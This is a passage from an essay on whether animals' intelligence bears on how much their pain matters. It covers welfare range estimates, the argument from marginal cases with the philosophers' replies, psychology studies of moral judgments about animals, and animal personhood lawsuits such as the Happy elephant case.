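| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

The chicken's median welfare range is about 130 times what its neuron count would suggest. A welfare range doesn't measure any particular pain, so the figure doesn't mean that a burn hurts a chicken a third as much as it hurts a person, or that three chickens are worth one person. The figure is also adjusted for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. To use invented numbers, an animal with an 80% chance of being sentient, and a range of 0.4 if it is, would score about 0.32.

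The estimates are so uncertain that the 95th percentile for pigs is about 200 times the 5th. A pig's worst pain might be trivial by human standards or as bad as anything a person can feel. The researchers call the numbers "placeholders" and are more confident in broader claims. They think that if the pigs, chickens and fish they studied are sentient, there is a 65% chance that these animals' welfare ranges are within a factor of ten of ours.

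Fischer and colleagues later turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in which Fischer says there is still no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. The book's average estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.27 for octopuses, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. The carp estimate is nearly three times its earlier median and the fly estimate more than five times, which shows how much the scores of less studied animals depend on the details of the method. When announcing the book for Rethink Priorities, Fischer stood by the looser conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain.

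Missing evidence about a trait also lowers an animal's score in the models. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that there is rarely evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that emotional traits are among the least studied. The team suspects that these gaps are largely why carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens. Bees score higher than salmon, which the researchers find implausible, but they had no principled way to correct it.

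A more basic problem is that many of the traits behind these figures are signs of intelligence, such as the ability to stop doing something that no longer earns a reward. An animal therefore scores higher partly because it is more intelligent, so the scores can't be independent evidence that more intelligent animals suffer more. The researchers had reasons for including these traits, since on some theories pleasure and pain exist to guide learning and decisions. But if Dawkins or Akhtar is right, some of the traits should lower the score.

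Caplan thinks a cow's pain matters far less than an equal pain in a person, so even perfect estimates of how much cows suffer wouldn't refute him, though they could refute someone who dismisses cows' suffering by claiming that cows hardly feel anything.

### Findings that would change the answer

Akhtar's claim about expecting pain to end should be possible to test. Researchers could teach animals that one sound means an unpleasant procedure is about to finish and another means it will continue, then see whether the first sound calms them before the procedure ends. They could do this during veterinary treatment the animals need anyway, to avoid hurting them just for the experiment. If pigs calmed down and chickens didn't, that would be evidence that intelligence makes at least some pains easier to bear. If chickens calmed down just as much, Akhtar's argument would apply to fewer animals than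 she supposes.

Measuring how much the pain itself hurts is harder. Researchers would be helped by a brain signal that closely matched people's reports of pain and fell when a painkiller or a distraction made the pain milder. If the same circuits produced a much weaker signal in less intelligent mammals with similar injuries, Huemer's proposal would be considerably more plausible, while an equally strong signal would make it considerably less so. The brains of fish, and even more those of crabs and insects, are so different from mammal brains that researchers would first need a theory of what makes a brain state painful.

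## Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Even an exact measure of pain wouldn't settle whether an equal pain matters less in a less intelligent being. Philosophers often test that idea on humans, because some humans have no more cognitive capacity than a dog or a pig. Bentham did this when he compared a horse with a month-old baby. The usual argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some humans have cognitive capacities no greater than those of some animals.
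2. Cruelty to these humans is no less wrong than cruelty to other humans.
3. So low cognitive capacity does not by itself make cruelty less wrong.

The words "by itself" matter because low capacity could still make cruelty to a pig less wrong if humans have some other feature that makes up for their low capacity and pigs don't. So the argument is mostly a challenge to identify that feature.

Premise 1 applies to very few adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* limits the debate to people whose disabilities, present from birth or soon after, prevent them from developing capacities such as self-consciousness or practical reasoning. People with mild or moderate disabilities have these capacities. The same entry shows how firmly we hold something like premise 2 in medicine. Researchers do painful and often lethal experiments on chimpanzees and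 other primates, but they may enrol a person with a cognitive disability in a potentially harmful study only if the person is likely to benefit, the risk of harm is negligible and a legal representative consents. These protections apply even if the person understands the study no better than a chimpanzee would.

Most philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Critics dispute the name because it implies that the typical adult is the standard human being, and that babies and disabled people are borderline examples whose status needs special justification. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) instead uses the term "nonparadigm humans", which sounds less dismissive but keeps the typical adult as the paradigm.

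### Fred's puppies

In *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (2004), the philosopher Alastair Norcross applies the argument to farming. He imagines a man named Fred who can't enjoy chocolate because a car accident damaged the gland that makes the necessary hormone. Puppies produce this hormone in their brains when they suffer severely, so Fred keeps puppies in tiny cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers them at about six months. He takes no pleasure in hurting them and does it only so that he can enjoy chocolate again.

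Nearly everyone thinks Fred acts terribly. Norcross asks how people who buy factory-farmed meat are any better, since most of them could eat well without it. They pay somebody else to raise the animals, and a single purchase may change nothing, but Norcross thinks even a small chance of preventing a great deal of suffering is a reason not to buy the meat. Meat-eaters can't defend themselves by appealing to intelligence either, because a puppy isn't obviously more intelligent than a pig.

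A determined meat-eater could say that Fred doesn't wrong the puppies either, since they can't reason. To test this claim on the humans in premise 1, suppose the hormone came from human infants who could reason no better than the puppies. If Fred would wrong the infants, then an inability to reason isn't enough to make his treatment of the puppies acceptable, and the meat-eater has to find another difference between the infants and the puppies.

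### What a child will become

The obvious difference between babies and animals is that most babies grow up to be intelligent. When Huemer objected that Caplan's view would permit torturing babies for fun, Caplan first replied that babies are already intelligent. He argued that intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, and that a baby goes from knowing no languages to knowing one in a couple of years. This is a reasonable point about healthy toddlers, but if the importance of pain depends on learning speed, a toddler's pain might matter more than that of an adult who has struggled for years to learn a second language.

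Caplan falls back on the view that suffering matters more in beings that will normally become intelligent, though probably not as much as in beings that already are. On this view, a baby's pain matters more than a cow's but probably less than an equal pain in an adult. So Caplan seems to avoid the argument partly by giving up premise 2, which few parents would do.

It is also unclear why a capacity that someone will have later should count now. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that having the potential for something doesn't entitle anyone to be treated as if they already had it. A medical student may become an excellent surgeon, but that is no reason to let her operate today. Potential is much more clearly relevant to killing, because a baby who dies loses the life it would have grown into, but it seems to have little to do with why it is wrong to give a baby a burn that heals in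 a week.

Some babies will never become intelligent. Burning a newborn with a heart defect that will kill it within days is no less cruel than burning a healthy one. One could reply that babies *normally* become intelligent, but that argument relies on what is normal for humans and no longer on what this baby will become.

Caplan also argues that most disabled adults are much more intelligent than almost any animal, which is true. He adds that in the rare cases where a human is at an animal's mental level, we consider euthanasia or "pulling the plug". But people usually consider these for the patient's own sake, and they insist that the death be painless. Their willingness to let a patient die doesn't suggest that hurting the patient would matter less.

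### What someone could have been

Kagan tries to include people who have no potential left. He calls a being a "person" if it is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and a "modal person" if it isn't a person but could have been one. Someone who suffered brain damage in the womb is a modal person because they would have become a person without the damage. On Kagan's view, this gives them a higher moral status than an animal with the same capacities. Lloyd explains that modal personhood comes in degrees. His dog Fido might have been a person in a world with an extraordinary genetic therapy for dogs, but that world is so unlike ours that the possibility adds very little to Fido's moral status.

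This is close to how many people feel about such an injury, that someone has missed out on a life meant for them. DeGrazia agrees that a near miss can justify greater regret, but doubts that it justifies higher moral status. A football team gets no points for a field goal attempt that bounces off an upright, even though its fans may be more upset than if the kick had gone wide.

The view also makes someone's status depend on how they came to be disabled. DeGrazia compares two infants who lack the brain structures needed for consciousness. One lacks them because of an accident of development, the other because of genes it could not have existed without. Only the first could have been a person, so the view gives only the first the higher status. Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual, but if it would have, he is inclined to accept that the second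 infant's status is no higher than a comparable animal's.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, thinks this problem affects far more people. He holds that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism. In most people with severe congenital disabilities, the physical basis for becoming a person was lost before consciousness began. If McMahan is right, these individuals did not yet exist when that basis was lost, so they never could have become persons and aren't modal persons. His account of identity is controversial, as he admits. But it would be odd if we had to settle the metaphysics of identity to know how much a patient's pain matters.

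McMahan's other objection doesn't depend on that account. Kagan's official definition covers those who could have been persons but no longer can be, which leaves out healthy babies. If Kagan adds beings that can still become persons, a late foetus may count for more than a severely disabled adult, because the foetus is closer to being a person. The wider definition could also include dogs. If scientists learned to insert a gene sequence that made a dog's brain grow until the dog was a person, every ordinary dog might then be a potential person, although the dogs themselves would not have changed.

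Lloyd considers whether the view could be justified by the idea that bad luck shouldn't take away anyone's moral status. He imagines a child whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and another whose family has been poor for generations. The first came much closer to being rich, but we don't owe that child more help. Lloyd also asks why good luck would work differently. If a genetic fluke gave a dog a human-level mind, Kagan would give the dog the higher status, so on Kagan's view luck can raise an individual's status even if it can't lower it.

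Lloyd thinks these difficulties are part of a dilemma for anyone who ranks people above animals. If status depends on an individual's actual capacities, some disabled people rank with animals. If it depends on some other feature, that feature tends to be "so far removed from a subject's actual capacities" that we can't see why it matters. This is a fair objection to modal personhood in particular, because a burn hurts a disabled man just as much however close he came to becoming a person.

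### The normal life of the species

Another reply is that even humans who can't reason belong to a species whose members normally can. Hsiao's "root capacity" for reason is a version of this idea. T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist like Carruthers, says that we must be able to justify our actions at least to beings "of a kind that is normally capable" of holding attitudes for reasons. This covers every human, whatever the cause of any disability. The same rule would protect a Martian who wasn't rational if Martians normally were, and would require rational Martians to respect disabled humans, so it isn't simply favouritism towards our own species.

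McMahan calls this "moral alchemy" because it turns facts about some individuals into demands about how to treat others. Even if nearly all humans could swim, that would be no reason to throw someone who can't into deep water. A defender could answer that moral status is more like citizenship, which people get through membership in a group. Citizenship shows that such a rule is possible, but states grant citizenship, and if a state let people torture non-citizens, that would be no reason to think non-citizens' pain matters less.

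Lloyd uses a thought experiment to test the view that moral status depends on the typical capacities of one's species. Someone uses gene editing to split humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer have fertile children together. By an extraordinary coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with the same severe, heritable cognitive disability, while only a few B-humans are. The view then ranks the disabled A-humans below the disabled B-humans, although they don't differ as individuals. Defenders of species norms can reply that a norm isn't an average, so A-humans are still rational by nature even if none of them can reason. But because the disability is heritable, it would be hard to say after a thousand generations why rationality was still the norm for A-humans.

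Setiya (2019), in *Humanism*, defends the more direct view that being human is itself ethically relevant. On this view, humans have rights against us that other animals lack, and people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth. Cora Diamond and others similarly argue that "human being" is already a moral concept. When we learn it, we learn that humans have names and that we don't eat them, even when they are dead.

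This view describes well how most of us think, and it doesn't depend on finding a hidden capacity in a disabled child. It also doesn't guarantee other animals any protection. A critic will ask why being human should matter in itself when race and sex don't, and "because we are human" would persuade only those who benefit. Even if the critic is wrong, the fact that people don't eat each other is no reason to think a chicken's pain matters less than equal pain in a child.

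### Relations among humans

Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, base the moral difference between humans and animals on relations among people rather than on individual abilities. Humans talk to each other, trade, share political institutions and raise children. Francis and Norman argue that these relations together create a human community, whose members may give more weight to each other's interests than to similar interests of animals. They don't count a dog swapping a ball for a biscuit as real trade, though they allow that a shepherd and a sheepdog may really be working together.

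Babies belong to this community early on. They smile back at people within weeks of birth, and their relationships grow fuller as adults respond to them. Francis and Norman contrast this with extreme cases of disability, where a child can't develop significantly and the adult's role is "purely custodial". They also say that our obligations to infants born with almost no brain are in question. So the reply protects some of the people in premise 1 less securely than others.

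A person's protection would also seem to depend on whether anyone has a relationship with them. An orphan with a very severe disability, abandoned by everyone, has few of these ties, if any. Scanlon avoids this problem by appealing to birth alone. He holds that being born to a human gives other humans a reason to treat someone as one of their own. But as McMahan points out, intelligent Martians would not share that tie. It seems just as wrong for a Martian to burn a disabled child for fun as for a human, so the tie can't be what makes it wrong.

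Francis and Norman accept that, other things being equal, it is wrong to make animals suffer, and they call modern intensive farming "quite disgracefully and unnecessarily cruel". They use relations among humans to argue that people may kill animals for food and do some experiments on them, not that people may torment them. To the worry that their view would excuse mistreating foreigners, they reply that the ancient Greeks traded and talked with the people they called barbarians, and European settlers did the same with indigenous Americans, so these groups already stood in the relevant relations.

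### Kittay's objection

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to the comparison with animals altogether, partly because of the evidence. According to *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017), the American Philosophical Association blog's report on one of her talks, Kittay said that people like her daughter understand much more than they can show. For instance, her daughter has made clear that she wants others to see her as a woman. Kittay has also argued that we have no reason to assume that any human fits the philosophers' description.

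McMahan replies that some humans very probably do. The brain develops gradually before and after birth, and the process can stop at any stage, including before the relevant capacities appear. He is probably right that such people exist, but a doctor or philosopher can't identify them from this argument. Carers often report that someone who seemed unresponsive at first turned out to have clear moods and preferences after they had spent months together. A philosopher who uses a real group of patients as an example could easily be wrong about them.

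The comparison can also do harm. The philosopher Alice Crary describes a "horrific history" in which people compared those with cognitive disabilities to animals to urge their subordination, abuse and killing. The argument from marginal cases uses the comparison for the opposite purpose, but it works only if the audience accepts premise 2. Someone who already thinks little of disabled people could accept premise 1, reject premise 2 and conclude that both groups count for less. This is a good reason to take care over how and where one makes the argument, and to leave out named conditions, but it doesn't show that either premise is false.

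Kittay also thinks that no argument should persuade us to give up our conviction that it would be terribly wrong to do painful experiments on a person who cannot consent and would not benefit. Most people who use the argument would agree, because that conviction is very close to premise 2. They disagree with Kittay about animals. We can be sure that a disabled child matters as much as anyone without being sure that a pig matters less. Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay’s Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, accepts that people with cognitive disabilities are moral persons but rejects the part of Kittay's strategy that excludes other animals.

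### Where this leaves less intelligent animals

Being human or belonging to a rational species protects no animal we know of. Potential and modal personhood don't either, unless someone invents a therapy that could make dogs persons. Relationships with humans protect a few animals, such as pets and perhaps sheepdogs, but that protection doesn't depend on intelligence. A slow-witted family hamster would get more of it than a clever wild rat. Even if one of these replies succeeds, it only explains why a human with low intelligence has extra protection. A chicken lacks that protection, and how much its pain counts depends on the rest of the theory. Caplan would still count it for almost nothing, while Kagan, like Francis and Norman, would count it enough to condemn factory farming.

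Other replies exclude fewer humans. Kittay has suggested basing moral status on the capacity to give and receive love, and other philosophers have suggested the capacity to care about things. These criteria include many people who can't plan or reason abstractly, but they probably also include some animals and leave out a few humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry proposes presuming that every human has full moral status, because we tend to underestimate disabled people and because treating them as members of our community helps them become more responsive. According to the entry, such treatment works better between humans than between a human and a dolphin. But people also underestimate animals, so part of the case for caution applies to them too.

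Lloyd thinks the simplest view is that all beings that can feel have the same moral status. The disabled child and the chicken then both count because burning hurts them, regardless of what either might have been. But this view gives no moral standing to infants born without the capacity for consciousness. It may also imply that we should usually treat a typical person's toothache before a disabled person's, because the typical person has more to lose from it. Lloyd finds that implication much easier to accept than the claim that equal interests count unequally, and adds that a non-consequentialist could ignore small differences in what people stand to lose. But if a toothache is equally bad for a disabled person and a dog, that non-consequentialist still has no reason to help the person first.

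Many people will find that hard to accept, and our relations with other humans could justify giving them some priority. Francis and Norman note that we might not blame a parent who can save only one child for choosing their own. Perhaps we may similarly help a fellow human before a dog in equal pain. But that parent still may not burn someone else's child for a small benefit to their own, and a preference for helping humans doesn't by itself permit burning the dog.

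## How people judge harm to more and less intelligent animals

Steinbock, Caplan and Kagan all rely partly on what they expect most people to think about humans and animals. Psychologists have tested some of those expectations.

### Torture and killing

Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, ran three studies with 472 participants. In the first, 149 people in the US and Canada read about someone who shoots random victims dead for fun, instantly and painlessly, and someone else who captures random victims, tortures them for a short time and lets them go. Half read about animal victims and half about human ones. They rated which was worse on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). On average, participants judged torture worse when the victims were animals (3.0) and killing worse when they were people (4.5).

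In the second study, 161 students judged 22 victims, including an ant, an orangutan, a baby and an accountant. They considered torture worse than killing for all 11 animals and seven of the 11 humans. For the other four humans, they didn't clearly consider either one worse. They also rated how well each victim could think (its "agency") and feel (its "experience"). The more agency they attributed to a victim, the worse they considered killing it relative to torturing it. Ratings of experience showed the opposite pattern.

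We would expect roughly this result if people agreed with Singer and McMahan that intelligence mainly affects what a victim loses by dying. But the students rated both harms on one scale, so a higher score for the orangutan could mean that killing it seemed worse or that torturing it seemed less bad.

In the third study, which separated torture from killing, another 163 students imagined two criminals who had each captured a victim. They judged either two tortures or two painless killings, and said which criminal they would stop, which act was worse, who was more evil and who deserved more punishment. Myers and colleagues combined the answers into a score for each victim, positive if students tended to favour that victim over the others. A negative score doesn't mean that they approved of the harm.

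| Victim | Can think (1–5) | Can feel (1–5) | Condemnation of torture | Condemnation of killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

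Students condemned a harm more strongly the more they thought the victim could feel. Once the researchers accounted for this, how well the victim could think made no detectable difference, even though about half of the students were judging killings. This result makes the second study's finding about killing less certain.

The students thought the octopus was cleverer than the cow but less able to feel, and they condemned torturing the cow very slightly more. That gap is tiny compared with how much individual answers varied, so it shows little by itself. The ant and the pigeon are a clearer example. Students rated the ant as slightly cleverer than the pigeon but less able to feel, and they condemned torturing it much less. (Ants and pigeons differ in many other ways, of course.)

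The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to. Also, two of the four questions about feeling asked about empathy and complex emotions such as guilt, which probably take a fair amount of intelligence. So the result is better evidence that people care about an animal's emotional life than that they care only about its capacity for pain.

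### Other things people go by

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue from their own experiments that people use experience and agency as two independent cues to moral standing. They suggest this is why one philosophical tradition bases moral standing on feeling and another on complex thought. Theriault and Young (2014) say that earlier research had tied moral standing almost entirely to experience. The third study by Myers and colleagues fits that earlier research better, but its two ratings overlap too much to rule out a separate role for agency.

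In four studies reported in *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people also give an animal less moral standing if it has a harmful disposition, regardless of how intelligent it is or how much it can suffer. Participants responded to the disposition rather than the animal's ability to act on it, and they were mainly concerned about harm to humans. None of the philosophers discussed so far would say that an animal's suffering matters less because it has a harmful disposition.

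Appearance matters too. In *Animal Images Database* (Possidónio, Graça and colleagues, 2019), 509 Portuguese participants each rated 12 animals from a set of 120 photographs. Cuteness was by far the best predictor of wanting to care for the animals, and edibility of finding it acceptable to kill them for human use. Perceived capacity to feel made a small difference to both, and perceived capacity to think made none after adjusting for the other ratings. However, the analysis used each participant's average ratings, so it partly compares people who are more and less fond of animals.

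### Equal pain, unequal intelligence

Another way to separate thinking from feeling is to tell participants that all the victims can feel the same amount of pain. In *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues did this with 250 Americans, who read about chimpanzees with "lower" and "higher" mental capacity. The higher-capacity chimpanzees had some language, could make basic plans and had some sense of right and wrong. If a medicine could save only one of two dying chimpanzees, 48% of participants would give it to the one with higher capacity, 51% said that saving either was equally right, and fewer than 1% preferred to save the one with lower capacity. When the choice was between two cognitively impaired humans, only 32% preferred to save the one with higher capacity.

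About half of the participants gave some weight to chimpanzees' mental capacity when the capacity for pain was equal, but they were choosing whose life to save. Someone who thinks equal pains always count equally could still save the chimpanzee that makes plans, because it has more to lose by dying. A better test would have asked participants which of two chimpanzees should get a single dose of painkiller when both were going to recover.

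A newer study of adults and children in the US and Spain, *Becoming Speciesist*, has the same limitation, but it gives some idea of how much weight people put on intelligence. Participants heard a story in which a magical snowfall had made some monkeys and people very clever and others less so, although all of them could still feel equal pain. Two boats were sinking, and the participant could save only one. Adults in both countries tended to save a clever monkey, which could talk and plan for the future, over a less clever one. But when the choice was between one clever monkey and five less clever ones, Spanish adults tended to save the five. (The researchers didn't ask the Americans.)

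This counts against Caplan's claim that his premise is highly intuitive. He would sacrifice a million cows for one intelligent creature, whereas most of these adults wouldn't sacrifice five ordinary monkeys for one that could talk. The researchers used a convenience sample of only 91 adults, so the exact ratio could easily be different elsewhere, but it would have to be very different to support Caplan's claim.

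### Animals that people eat

In the first study in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016), 59 Americans read about "trablans", an invented species on a distant planet. Some read that trablans use tools and solve problems, and others that they often fail to learn even simple rules. Scientists on the planet had enough food but were considering hunting trablans to make it last longer. Among participants who read about intelligent trablans, 94% voted against hunting them, compared with 61% of those who read about unintelligent ones.

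Intelligence clearly made a difference. But most participants still wanted to leave the unintelligent trablans alone, so they didn't make the reverse inference. (The other 39% may have made it, or they may simply have thought that hunting for food is fine.)

The second study used 143 people in Britain who ate pork. They read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either quite smart compared with dogs or intellectually inferior to them. They then read how people farm and mistreat the animal, and rated how bad and guilty they felt and how wrong it was to eat it. These are the average levels of concern, from 0 to 100:

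| Animal | Described as less intelligent | Described as more intelligent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigs | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |

The increase was statistically significant for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs. Piazza and Loughnan conclude from this that people disregard intelligence in an animal they eat. However, the three increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.32), so the smaller increase for pigs could easily be due to chance.

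Their third study, which had 117 participants and covered only pigs, is more convincing. Some participants gave their own reactions, while others predicted those of "John", a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon. In the first group, average concern was 43 among people who read that pigs were clever and 33 among people who read that pigs were less clever. The averages predicted for John were 60 and 29. This time the increase was significantly larger for John, and the researchers found the same pattern in another sample of 168.

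Piazza and Loughnan explain this as motivated reasoning, in which people use evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that suits them. Someone who likes bacon and learns that pigs are clever can give up bacon, deny that pigs are clever, or decide that cleverness doesn't matter. Participants who read the flattering description did rate pigs as much more intelligent, but they didn't become much more concerned about them.

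Another possible explanation is that when a story mentions that a man has just found out how clever pigs are, readers assume the discovery will change him. They might then exaggerate John's reaction without being defensive about their own. The researchers could check this by repeating the study with people who don't eat pork. If these people also expected John to be moved much more than they were themselves, a wish to keep eating pork couldn't be the reason.

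Bastian and colleagues (2012) argued that meat-eaters reduce the tension between caring about animals and eating them by seeing the animals they eat as having less of a mind. *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated that work as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan in advance. The results supported the idea, though one was weaker than in the original study. If the idea is right, some people think pigs are unintelligent because they eat them, rather than the reverse.

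### Sacrificing a few to save many

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised but did not endorse the idea of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may kill one animal whenever that saves more animals, but we may not do the same with people. Kagan and Lloyd both expect many people to accept this about rabbits. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) review ten studies with 4,662 participants that tested whether most people think this way.

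In one of these studies, 918 participants imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine. To develop it, the scientists would have to infect and kill ten healthy members of the same species. The table shows how many participants said that killing the ten would never be right, however many others it saved.

| Species | Never right |
| --- | --- |
| Humans | 65% |
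| Squirrels | 39% |
| Dogs | 36% |
| Pandas | 34% |
| Chimpanzees | 30% |
| Pigs | 25% |

So people object to sacrificing animals too, only much less strongly. Kahane and Caviola think that the best description of common sense is that animals have the same kind of protection as people but a weaker form of it, which is close to Kagan's own view. (In another study, participants even stopped short of fully approving of destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. A slight reluctance is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the victim can be wronged.)

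Chimpanzees rank below squirrels, which is surprising if intelligence is what protects animals. The differences between animals are fairly small, though, and Kahane and Caviola report that participants tended to protect animals more if they thought them more intelligent or more able to suffer. But neither capacity fully explains why humans get so much more protection. Participants thought it much worse to sacrifice humans with severe cognitive impairments than chimpanzees, even after reading that the chimpanzees had greater cognitive capacities.

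Participants also thought it worse to sacrifice patients in a permanent vegetative state than puppies, even though the patients could feel nothing and the puppies could feel a great deal. Kahane and Caviola take this as evidence that people protect humans simply for being human. That is probably part of the explanation, but the patients also have families and once had wishes about how others should treat them.

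In one study about pain rather than death, researchers told 208 students in Oxford about a planned project that would carry out painful experiments on 50 human infants or 50 young pigs, without lasting harm, to help thousands of others of the same species. The students could donate part of their £3 payment to a campaign against the project, which was fictional. They gave an average of 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs. Infants are no better at reasoning than young pigs, so their present intelligence can't explain the difference, though what they will become might.

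Children are less likely than adults to put humans first. In a study by Wilks and colleagues that Kahane and Caviola describe, 61% of adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs, but 71% of children aged six to ten would save the dogs. About a third of the children would even save one dog over one person. They rated the minds of dogs and people much as adults did, so they weren't simply unaware that people are cleverer. Kahane and Caviola suggest that children learn to put humans first as they grow up, perhaps partly to justify eating meat.

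### From what people think to what is right

Surveys can disprove a philosopher's claim that everyone finds a view obvious, but they can't establish whether the view is right. Even if every adult in Spain thought that a clever monkey's burns mattered more than a dull one's, we would still have to ask why they should.

Surveys can affect how much an intuition counts as evidence, though. McMahan thinks we should presume that common moral intuitions are reliable unless we can trace them to a discrediting source, such as collective self-interest. Kahane and Caviola consider an argument that people's belief in animals' lower status has such a source. People seem to favour humans partly because of species alone, and partly because it suits them and makes eating meat more comfortable, and these reasons are unlikely to lead anyone to the moral truth. Kahane and Caviola think it is too early to dismiss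 the belief entirely, but conclude that the real difference in status is probably much smaller than most people assume.

That conclusion depends on the experiments and on the moral premise that being human doesn't matter in itself. Psychologists can find out that people favour humans as such, but this discredits the intuition only if the premise is true, and Setiya and Diamond reject it. The argument about self-interest, which resembles Huemer's charge that Caplan is biased, is stronger because it doesn't rely on that premise.

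Arguments that people's judgments are biased can support giving animals either more moral weight or less. If adults give pigs too little weight because they like bacon, children may give dogs too much because dogs are cute.

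## Defending animals by showing how intelligent they are

Campaigners and lawyers often try to make people care more about an animal by showing how clever it is. Bekoff fears that this makes life worse for animals that seem less clever. Praising elephants for their intelligence could, for instance, make people feel freer to mistreat hens. Or people might treat hens no worse than before, but hens would miss the benefit of an argument that covered them too. This missed benefit seems more likely than the harm Bekoff fears, and it is much harder to detect.

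### Wise's argument from autonomy

The American lawyer Steven Wise made the best-known attempt to win legal rights for animals by describing their minds. The law distinguishes persons, who can have rights, from things, which persons can own, and it mostly treats animals as things. Wise wanted judges to recognise some animals as persons. According to Davidson, in *Justice for All?*, he based his case on "practical autonomy". An animal has it if it can want something, intentionally try to get it, and has enough sense of itself to understand, at least dimly, that it is the one wanting and trying. Wise thought any such being should have basic liberty rights, which protect its body and freedom almost absolutely.

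In *Drawing the Line* (2002), Wise gave animals autonomy values between 0 and 1 and sorted them into four categories. He held that animals at 0.90 or above, such as great apes and bottlenose dolphins, clearly qualified for liberty rights. He gave African elephants 0.75, dogs 0.68 and honeybees 0.59. Below 0.90, an animal's claim to these rights weakened as its score fell, and how low a score a court should accept depended on how cautious it should be when the evidence is uncertain.

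Two decimal places suggest more precision than anyone has. Wise's list of qualifying animals also grew. Nussbaum (2017), in *Working with and for Animals*, notes that Wise wrote about chimpanzees and bonobos in 2000 and later included all the great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins.

Wise treats practical autonomy as enough for liberty rights, which doesn't imply that animals without it have no rights. Davidson mentions that they might still have "equality rights", which require the law to treat like cases alike. But an equality right helps a hen only if some relevantly similar animal already has the protection she needs.

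### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

Wise led the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals. It relies on habeas corpus, a centuries-old procedure for asking a court whether someone's detention is lawful. Its early clients included the chimpanzees Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in New York State, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) recounts their cases. The group gave the courts statements from primatologists about how closely chimpanzees resemble humans in communication, autonomy and other respects. It argued that detaining the chimpanzees at all was unlawful, and asked the courts to send them to a sanctuary. It didn't accuse the owners of cruelty or ask for better cages.

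The courts refused. In 2014 an appeals court reasoned that chimpanzees can't have rights because they can't bear legal duties. Babies can't bear legal duties either, but they still have a right not to be locked up. Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, rejects the link between rights and duties and thinks rights should depend on the nature of the individual, particularly its autonomy.

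In 2022 New York's highest court decided *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, a case about Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years and had passed the mirror test in a 2006 study. Experts described elephants' self-awareness, long-term memory, problem-solving and empathy, and the zoo disputed almost none of this. Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but ruled that this had no bearing on the case. She held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", and that an animal can't qualify for it by being intelligent or autonomous or by having emotions.

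DiFiore answered the problem of babies by saying that animals can take on duties "neither individually nor collectively". This answer resembles the view that moral status depends on what is normal for a species, and has the same weakness, because other people's ability to sign contracts doesn't explain why a baby should be free.

DiFiore also pointed out that the group wanted to move Happy from one enclosure to another, whereas habeas corpus normally frees a prisoner. Her other main concern was that a ruling for Happy could extend to other animals and so disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership. If elephants qualify, she asked, what about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens? Farms confine many of these animals far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy.

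The New York court had the opposite worry from Bekoff. It feared that if it protected an elephant, it would eventually have to protect a chicken. If the court was right, a victory for intelligent animals would be hard to limit to them, but that was also one of its reasons for ruling against the elephant.

Two judges dissented. Judge Wilson quoted Bentham's footnote and asked whether keeping an elephant captive could ever be "so cruel, so antithetical to the essence of an elephant" that a court should be able to step in. He would have weighed the value of keeping Happy confined against the value of releasing her. DiFiore objected that this approach seemed to rely on a test of "functional intelligence" that nobody could apply to humans and that showed only that elephants pass and ants don't.

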